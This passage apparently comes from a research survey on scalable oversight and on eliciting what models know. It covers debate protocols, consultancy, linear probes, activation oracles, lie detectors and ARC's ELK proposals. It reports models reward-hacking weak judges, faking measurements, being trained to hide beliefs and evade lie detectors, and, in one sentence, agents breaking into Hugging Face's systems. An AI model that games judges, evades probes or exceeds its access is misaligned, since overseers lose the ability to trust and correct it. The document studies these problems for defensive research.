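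The vault is a case of this kind. Suppose several models learn about it only from the doctored footage, and each honestly concludes that the diamond is safe. Each answer makes the others easier to predict, so all of them could score well. A model that realized the diamond was gone might also score well if the expert could see from its explanation why the others would be fooled. But if it gave the correct answer without an explanation, it could lose points by making the others' answers look less likely.

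## Debate before a judge who cannot verify the claims

Debate asks a judge to weigh the reasoning behind an answer, which peer prediction does not require. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training a model by having two copies of it argue before a human judge. Both copies answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the copy that gave the most true and useful information. One copy wins only if the other loses, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

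### Narrowing a dispute to a single step

Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers from 1 to 100, when there are 25. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test a hundred. Alice has to say how many primes each half of the range contains. Her two figures must add up to 26, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a half that she has miscounted, and she splits that half in the same way. They repeat this until they reach a single number, which the judge can test.

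| Range that Bob disputes | Primes Alice claims | Actual primes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 |
| 98–100 | 1 | 0 |
| 99–100 | 1 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 99 is prime, and the judge refutes it by dividing 99 by 3. With a range of a billion numbers, the debate would last about 30 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number. Irving and colleagues prove that perfect debaters could in this way settle every question that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation would take far too long to carry out. They call this result an analogy because real models don't argue perfectly and people are not algorithms.

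The outcome of the debate depends on the last row of the table. If nobody could test whether 99 is prime, Alice could stand by her claim. Irving and colleagues note that debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.

In the experiment reported in "AI Safety via Debate", the judge could see some of the evidence directly. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and argued for different digits, one of them correct, by taking turns revealing pixels to a neural network that acted as the judge. A debater could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about what they showed. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels chosen at random and 88.9% of the time with six chosen by the debaters. The latter figure fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to commit to one digit in advance.

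A debate can also end in a checkable step that doesn't settle the original question. Two debaters who disagree about a computer simulation of the Onkalo repository could narrow their dispute to one step of the calculation. The judge could check that step and learn what the simulation predicts, but not whether the repository will behave as predicted.

Chance makes this harder. Suppose each step covers a century and includes random variation in how corrosive the groundwater is. Alice could present a run in which the water is slightly more corrosive than average in every one of a thousand centuries. Each century would look plausible, but the whole run would be almost impossible. Bob could expose this trick by pointing to the average. Irving and colleagues doubt that such evidence always exists, and they leave the problem open.

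### What the judge can learn from arguments alone

When the judge can't check the final claim, the debate is useful only as evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which it should change the judge's mind. If the two possible answers are A and B, then

odds of A after the debate = odds of A before × Pr(transcript | A is true) / Pr(transcript | B is true).

A judge might start with even odds on whether Adams gave Challis a written position for Neptune in September 1845. Alice argues that he did, citing Challis's letter to the magazine and the note from Adams's papers. Bob replies that the letter came only after the planet's discovery and that the date on the note is in someone else's handwriting.

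The judge can confirm all of this by examining the documents. Suppose the judge decides that such a letter is twice as likely if Adams delivered the position as if he didn't, that such a note is one and a half times as likely, and that the two pieces of evidence are independent. Starting from even odds, the odds become 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3, or a probability of 75%. The judge could have reached the same figure by studying the documents alone, although Bob's remark about the handwriting may have saved time.

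The debaters then have to argue about the handover itself. Alice says that Adams would hardly have worked out a position without showing it to the director of the observatory. Bob says that people often write notes and never deliver them. They could make these arguments equally well whatever happened in 1845, so the ratio for this part of the transcript is 1 and the odds stay at 3. More eloquent debaters would not change this, because all they know about that September comes from the surviving evidence, and their arguments can't contain more information about the handover than that evidence does.

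A contradiction might still change the odds. Suppose Bob calls the note genuine in one round and a forgery in another. At least one of those statements is false, but this is evidence against his answer only if debaters contradict themselves more often when they defend the wrong side. If they do so in 20% of debates when they are wrong and 10% when they are right, Bob's contradiction doubles the odds in Alice's favour, from 3 to 6. The judge would need to know those two rates, and developers can measure them only on questions whose answers they already know.

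The judge could also learn from what a debater admits under questioning. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a form of cross-examination in which the organisers save a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which doesn't know how the debate continued. A debater that wants to keep its story vague and fill in convenient details afterwards has to commit early or risk contradicting its own copy. This could help with the AI system that guards the diamond, which may have information about the theft. But Alice and Bob have nothing to admit about the meeting, because neither of them witnessed it.

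If lies are harder to defend than honest claims, a poor defence is evidence of a lie. But if Alice and Bob have no idea whether Adams delivered the note, neither is defending a claim they believe is false. If both wrongly believe that he didn't deliver it, Alice is arguing against her beliefs when she says he did, and her poorer defence would mislead the judge.

The best outcome of such a debate may be that one side convinces the judge that nobody can tell which answer is right. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and justifies it. They acknowledge that debate becomes useless if this argument always wins, and that the judge may not notice when a debater should have made it.

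### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate can fail even when the judge could check every step. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number so large that no known method can factor it in a reasonable time. An honest debater can show that it isn't prime by using quick tests that don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which, since knowing that would help to factor the number.

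In this example, the honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primes, which would explain why nobody can find the flaw. But Barnes and Christiano organised debates between people about physics problems and found that dishonest debaters could build similar arguments without such an obvious sign of trickery. The dishonest debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that the claim supports their answer, then repeat this with other claims. If the answer is wrong, about half of these claims will be false, and the debater can build on the false ones without knowing which they are.

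An honest argument can look much the same to the judge as a dishonest one. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation may be short for an AI system but impossibly long when broken down into steps that a person can judge. Either way, the judge sees a long argument that one side calls sound and the other says must contain a mistake somewhere. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. If 200 are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is about 99%. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for mistakes or robust enough that it would take many mistakes to overturn it. They think many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

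### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's task so that he no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, splits the question into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for whether the claims are true, including how they depend on one another.
3. Alice picks one claim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and splits it further.
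4. The protocol rewards Alice according to how far Bob's probability for a claim differs from what his probabilities for its parts imply, but only if she named the direction correctly.
5. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities for the parts.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still give a 0% chance that all ten are true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's figure is only 10 percentage points too low. If she uses the same trick on that claim, his error in the next round is about one point. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

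Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computation than she does. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability incorrectly.

This protection requires an honest Alice to have a stable argument, because Bob could otherwise defeat a correct one by casting a little doubt on many of its parts. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies would remove the majority, so ρ is 4. For a chain of 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion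 certainly wrong.

The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels into which she splits the question. With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/100,000,000 if ρ is 100. The payments show whether Alice was honest only if Bob's errors are smaller than that reward, and the computation he needs grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. The protocol is therefore best suited to conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence.

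The debate protocol still treats the human's verdict in the last round as the truth. If no person can find out whether the claim in that round is true, Bob does best by reporting the probability that the human will judge it true, as an evaluation simulator would.

### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a question as the smallest number of bits a judge has to inspect to settle a debate about it correctly. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit of logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. If the circuit has 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, the judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 identify the gate Bob means and 3 give its output and two inputs.

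Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge again needs only a few bits for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, with the number growing as the logarithm of the input's length. But some of those bits may come from the input itself, which holds the facts that the calculation starts from, and the judge has to be able to read them. Whether the sun shone on a day when nobody recorded the weather counts as one bit, like any other, even though no judge can read it.

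In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) describe a protocol in which a human judge accepts a claim based only on checks. The protocol has no opponent, so it is closer to consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer. In each round, the judge questions a language model and carries out a check. If a check fails, the judge rejects the claim. Each passed check adds evidence, and adds more the less likely a false claim would be to pass it. The judge accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold, and rejects it if the rounds run out first.

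In their example, an organiser checks a conference schedule against randomly chosen requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. Suppose there are 50 requirements and a bad schedule would violate at least ten. A bad schedule would pass each check with a probability of at most 0.8, so 14 passed checks bring the risk of accepting it below 5%. If a bad schedule might violate only one requirement, the organiser would need 149 random checks to reach the same level of risk, so checking all 50 requirements would be quicker.

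More checks also give a correct schedule more chances to be rejected. If the organiser wrongly fails 1% of valid requirements, a correct schedule passes all 14 checks 87% of the time but passes all 149 only 22% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues say that each application must supply its own limit on how often a false claim passes. For an inaccessible answer, there may be no useful limit. If the surviving documents would look the same whether or not Adams delivered his note, checking them adds no evidence, and the protocol would reject both the claim that he delivered it and the claim that he didn't. This is safer than accepting the more persuasive story, but it leaves the question unanswered. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a second language model in place of the person. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

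### Experiments in which the judge could check something

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes an apparent conflict between two experiments from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who couldn't see a text that the debaters had read. Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit when the judge could see the same information as the debaters. Part of the benefit in the earlier work may therefore have come from debaters revealing evidence that the judge couldn't see.

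Elasky and colleagues let the judge see everything. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In consultancy, the strong model then defended its solution. In debate, another copy of the strong model also acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions.

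| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |

In the three pairs with large gains, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tested the critic's claims. For instance, the critic might supply an input on which the program failed. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic's opinion to read. Later rebuttals made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to separate this explanation from general differences in ability. If the explanation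 is right, debate would help least where a critic can offer only an opinion.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. The AI advisers received relevant sources and cited them. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions. Among sceptical judges, final accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

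The consultants argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so some judges heard only the case for that answer. In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and a consultant who could cite sources argued against it. The judge still had the right answer at the end of only 49.3% of these sessions. Part of debate's advantage in this experiment is that every judge in a debate also heard someone defend the right answer.

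### Training models to win

These experiments tested debate as an aid to judges, without training models on the verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In ordinary training, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was right. In debate training, the model that wrote the solutions also learned to write critiques, and received more reward for a critique when the judge voted against the solution.

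With ordinary training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak of ordinary training. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have been nearly as good as debate, but developers need correct answers to know when accuracy has peaked.

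Debate also gave the model a new way to exploit the judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic's messages grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain real mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

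The judge in this experiment could solve about two-thirds of the problems without help, so it could test many critiques by doing some of the maths itself. When the answers are inaccessible, a judge cannot check critiques this way, and a critic that has learned what sounds convincing could mislead it.

### Experiments in which the judge had mainly arguments

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements for three turns of at most 100 words each. Unlike some earlier experiments, this one did not give the debaters privileged access to the answers. Each human judge chose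 between the two statements, read the debate and chose again.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a change unlikely to be due to chance. With consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Judges chose between two statements, so guessing would have been right half the time, and debate raised accuracy from below that level to somewhat above it. The 507 human judgments were spread across five experiments, so each comparison involved far fewer people.

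In a separate experiment, the judges read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a related one. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues say the benefit transferred, but the rise was not statistically significant in their own test. When groups of judges cast votes with different weights, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Results for model judges were mixed. When the researchers assigned the judges no prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this might be due to chance. When several similar models deliberated, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer adopted the right one. This happened even when the correct minority had been more confident. Carro and colleagues found the opposite pattern in more diverse groups.

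The human result shows that people can learn something from arguments they cannot directly verify. But the answers were facts that other people had established and published, and the debaters may have learned them in training. The debater with the true statement could draw on real, consistent details. Nobody has published such details about what passed between Adams and Challis.

An earlier experiment, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models argue better for what they believe. The researchers asked four models 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, several times and in different words. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently across rewordings, and took those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated the questions with a weaker model as judge, and won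 more often when defending their own beliefs.

This only weakly supports the idea that lies are harder to defend. The questions had no agreed correct answers, so the experiment can't show that true claims win. The judge may have shared many of the debaters' beliefs, since developers train language models on similar text, and may have favoured arguments it already agreed with. When another model compared the arguments in pairs, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as better, especially in clarity and relevance. The debaters also hadn't been trained to win debates, and such training might teach them to defend either side equally well. When Carro and colleagues described a judge with opposing views and let the models choose a side, the models tended to choose the judge's side over their own.

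## Reading what a model knows from its internal activations

The judge of a debate sees only what the models write, but developers can also examine the computation that produces it. If they could find the theft represented in the activations of the AI system that guards the diamond, they would not need to trust the system's answers.

This approach can uncover only information that a model has, so it can't settle what passed between Adams and Challis. The activations can contain at most a forecast for Onkalo in the year 90,000.

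### How a probe works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer it has a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word, and these numbers are its activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, the probe gives a statement this probability of being true:

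1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))).

Developers build and use a probe as follows:

1. Collect statements that they know to be true or false.
2. Run the model on each statement and record the activations at one layer.
3. Choose the weights and the constant so that the probabilities match the known answers as closely as possible.
4. Test the probe on other statements with known answers.
5. Apply it to a statement that nobody can check.

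The last step assumes that whatever separates true from false statements in the training set also separates them among statements nobody can check. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers. The first is +1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is +2 if most people would call the statement true and −2 if most would call it false. If people are right about every training statement, the two numbers have the same sign for all of those statements, and a probe could rely on either.

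A common way of fitting probes favours small weights, so it would weight both numbers in proportion to their size, say by 1 and 2. For a true statement that most people think is false, the numbers are 1 and −2. The weighted total is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, so the probe classifies the statement as false. This error can't be detected from the probe's training score, which is perfect.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

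Mallen and colleagues ran an early test of this assumption with "quirky" models, which make systematic errors when the prompt contains the name "Bob" and answer correctly when it contains "Alice". On addition questions, for example, a model with "Bob" in the prompt accepts a total only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 quirky models.

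Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer was also the answer the model was about to give, so a probe could have learned to predict the model's output instead of the truth. When the model's output was false, probes in the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer, but probes in later layers sometimes followed the output. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did almost as well on familiar questions as at its best layer.

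In the hardest test, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on the correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The share of the gap recovered was therefore

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.76,

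or 75% before rounding. The average conceals large differences. The same type of probe recovered 92% of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% on general science questions.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect unreliable outputs without working out the right answers. They recorded the typical pattern of probe scores across all layers for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the scores for other questions departed from it. The best version of this detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. It worked best on the sets where the name changed the model's answers most, which suggests it was not merely detecting the name.

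### Detecting faked measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases in which an AI system manipulates several measurements to make a task look successful. The deception is in the evidence instead of the model's answers. One of the paper's four datasets represents the vault in short computer programs, in which a robber and a protector act on a list that initially contains a diamond. Each program then measures the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of anything in the vault, and checks whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

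In one program, the robber removes the diamond but all three measurements still look right. A rock in the vault is as hard as a diamond, and the program has altered the functions that report the shine and the description.

The training data include 5,000 trusted programs, whose measurements always match the facts, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Every measurement looks right in half of the untrusted programs, made up of 40% where the diamond is there and 10% where it is gone. The training data don't show which untrusted programs belong to which group. The task is to turn a model that predicts measurements into one that detects the diamond.

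Roger and colleagues score a method by its AUROC at telling real successes from fake ones. A model that only predicted the measurements, even perfectly, would score 0.5, because the measurements are the same in both cases. Their techniques beat simple alternatives on most of the four datasets but left considerable room for improvement. For practical reasons, they created the mismatches themselves instead of training an AI system to tamper, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well detection works on tricks that a model has devised.

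### Facts that a model recognises but does not state

A model can also fail to state a fact even when no one trained it to give wrong answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing each correct answer with each plausible wrong one. The score is the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a ranking based on its internal computation scores higher than any ranking based on its output probabilities.

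One question in the study asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The question is harder because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The model's output gives two rankings of the candidate answers, one by the probability that the model writes each answer and one by the probability that it judges the answer true when asked. The probe gives a third ranking, which is based on the model's internal activations.

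| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

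The probe's score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best score from the outputs, across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on labelled answers to other questions and gave the output-based methods no such training. Some of the gap may come from that training.

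Hidden knowledge is also difficult to use. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest from 1,000 of the model's own answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer by hand wherever it was missing. If no evaluator could access the correct answer, nobody would know what to add. Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem because developers can run the probe on both options.

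### Translating activations into language

A probe answers only the question its developers trained it on. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to accept activations as input and answer any question about them in words. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. The researchers put placeholders in its prompt and add a recorded activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at each one, after scaling *v* to the same length as *h*:

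*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖.

Each oracle trained on about a million examples. These were questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions such as whether a statement was true, and requests for the words just before or after the recorded passage.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. One test was based on the game Taboo, which Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues had used in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) to study a model that hints at a secret word without stating it. Across 20 such models, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In a test with secret instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. But on one of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle did worse than a method that needed no access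 to activations, such as getting the model to complete a sentence that began "The secret is".

An oracle might succeed just by reconstructing the model's prompt. To rule this out, the researchers trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, then recorded activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name. The oracles correctly answered about 14% of questions about details such as the person's favourite food for open models, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. This shows that they can recover some information that isn't in the prompt. But the open models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so the oracles missed most of what those models could state.

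Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and were not trained to express uncertainty. The researchers could recognise wrong guesses in their experiments because they had planted the secret. If the answer were inaccessible, nobody could tell a fluent mistake from a discovery. An oracle also does almost the same job as the reporter in the vault. Its trainers can teach it about truth only with statements they can label, so it too could learn to predict what they would say.

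### Testing an interpretation by changing the activations

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, uses a different kind of validation. Its technique, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that an activation tends to make a model say, now or later. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in an activation would affect the final layer, and average the result over positions in a thousand prompts:

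*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(this layer).

Multiplying an activation by *J* estimates its effect on the final layer. The model's usual output step then turns that estimate into a ranked list of words.

The researchers gave a model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" ranked high in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. When they replaced the direction for "spider" in the activations with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required a similar unstated step, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

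These results show that the models use the information the lens finds. A probe's accuracy can't show this, because a probe may detect information that doesn't affect the model's answers. *J-Space*, a post on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the technique on an open model.

The lens is less useful for determining whether a model represents a particular claim as true. When the researchers told a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, "orange" was at the top of the list. If "thief" appeared while the vault's AI was processing doctored footage, it might likewise mean that the AI represented a theft as having happened, or only that it was representing the idea of one. The lens lists concepts without showing how they fit together, and most of them have to be single words or parts of words.

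The lens can also miss information that a model uses. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while a model processed a Spanish passage, the model reported that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Anthropic adds that models can recall simple facts without the representations that the lens identifies. A fact could therefore influence a model's behaviour without appearing in the list.

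### The truth or what people would say

The main objection to all these methods is that they may find what people would say instead of what is true. Farquhar and colleagues raised the same objection to consistency checks.

The experiments with known answers do little to meet this objection. In the quirky models, the probes distinguished the truth from Bob's mistakes, but almost no real person makes those mistakes, and the right answers were also what a well-informed person would say. Gekhman and colleagues took their correct answers from Wikidata, a public database, so people had already written those down too.

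In 2023 the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that other researchers had designed to recognise true statements, and found that they did not generalise reliably to negated ones. For example, a probe might learn to associate "Paris" with "capital of France". It would then score both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" highly. Such a probe detects familiar combinations of words, which usually coincide with truth only as long as the training statements contain no negations.

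A more recent test separates truth from a speaker's beliefs. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three language models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many probes failed, particularly when they had to distinguish correct from incorrect answers given under the same character's instructions.

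von Klinski and colleagues recommend training probes on data in which truth doesn't coincide with other concepts. Developers can do this for misconceptions that somebody has already corrected, by including true statements that most people reject. They can't do it for a mistake that everybody still makes, because they would give those statements the wrong labels.

### ARC's penalties and their counterexamples

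In 2021 Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would fall on the human simulator and spare the direct translator. ARC then held a contest for further ideas, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. According to Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a winning strategy had to handle every counterexample described so far. The main suggestions and the difficulties with them are roughly these:

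| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise complexity | A simulator needs a model of how people reason | If the AI represents the world very differently from people, translation may be more complex |
| Penalise computation time | A simulator has to work out what a person would infer, while the AI has already worked out what happened | Finding the answer in a huge representation may take longer than imitating a person's rough reasoning |
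| Penalise use of "downstream" information, such as the predicted footage | A translator can use the AI's representation of the events themselves | A simulator could work out the footage from that representation |
| Penalise reporters that would work with many predictors | A simulator needs only the actions and the footage, which any predictor can supply | A simulator could depend on irrelevant details of one predictor |
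| Penalise reporters that help to predict people's answers | A simulator contains a prediction of those answers | A simulator could scramble its computation so that it helps nobody |
| Reward answers that are sensitive to what is really happening | A simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same | A simulator could vary its answers at random |

In Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the scrambled simulator defeats a group of proposals. If imitating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, a scrambled imitation can still be simpler and faster than a translator. Penalties for complexity and computation time would then favour the scrambled imitation, and the extra penalty for helping to predict people would not apply to it. Even simple scrambling would be enough to defeat these particular proposals.

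Like ARC's other counterexamples, these show only that success isn't guaranteed. They also concern reporters that developers train from scratch. A linear probe can scramble little because it only computes a weighted sum of the model's activations. But that simplicity may also prevent it from translating a complicated representation of the world.

### Models trained to hide what they know

Linear probes can also lose accuracy when training changes the model. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested two types of probe and two other lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights. When prompts led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But both probes were much less accurate on 13 models he had trained to hold hidden beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

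Training can also target a probe directly. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a way to read knowledge that a model withholds, and shows that training can teach a model to evade it. Developers who rewarded a model for passing such a test would risk teaching it the same evasion, and without the correct answers they could not tell evasion from greater honesty. The paper recommends using its method as one signal in an audit, alongside other checks.

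## Asking about a model's own beliefs and intentions

A lie detector for language models compares a model's statements with its beliefs, so it can work only if the model has beliefs. Similarly, an account of what OpenAI's agents were trying to do when they broke into Hugging Face's systems can be true only if some fact about the agents determines what their aim was, however well the account fits the logs.

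### What would make it true that a model believes something

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the model. They ask whether it has some internal way of marking sentences as true or false, and set four conditions for calling such marks belief-like:

- Accuracy: the marks are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
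- Coherence: the marks fit together. If "Paris is in France" counts as true, its denial counts as false, and rewording the sentence makes no difference.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the marks works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the marks when it works out what to write. Researchers could reverse the mark on "umbrellas help keep people dry" and see whether the model now recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain.

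A model can meet each condition to varying degrees. Uniformity looks doubtful at present. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein would not find it helpful to say that a model has beliefs if none of its internal states met the conditions.

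Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers would have to find both a proposition and the model's attitude toward it, because the model might believe the proposition, have it as a goal, or merely suppose it for the sake of argument. A list of active concepts, like the one the Jacobian lens produces, isn't enough. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", which would record a system's goals, judgments and probabilities over time. So far, researchers can produce only fragments of such a record.

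On most theories that Chalmers surveys, what an internal state represents depends on what it correlates with, what it makes the system do, or both. He avoids the dispute over whether AI systems have minds by using a broader sense of "attitude" that doesn't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70.

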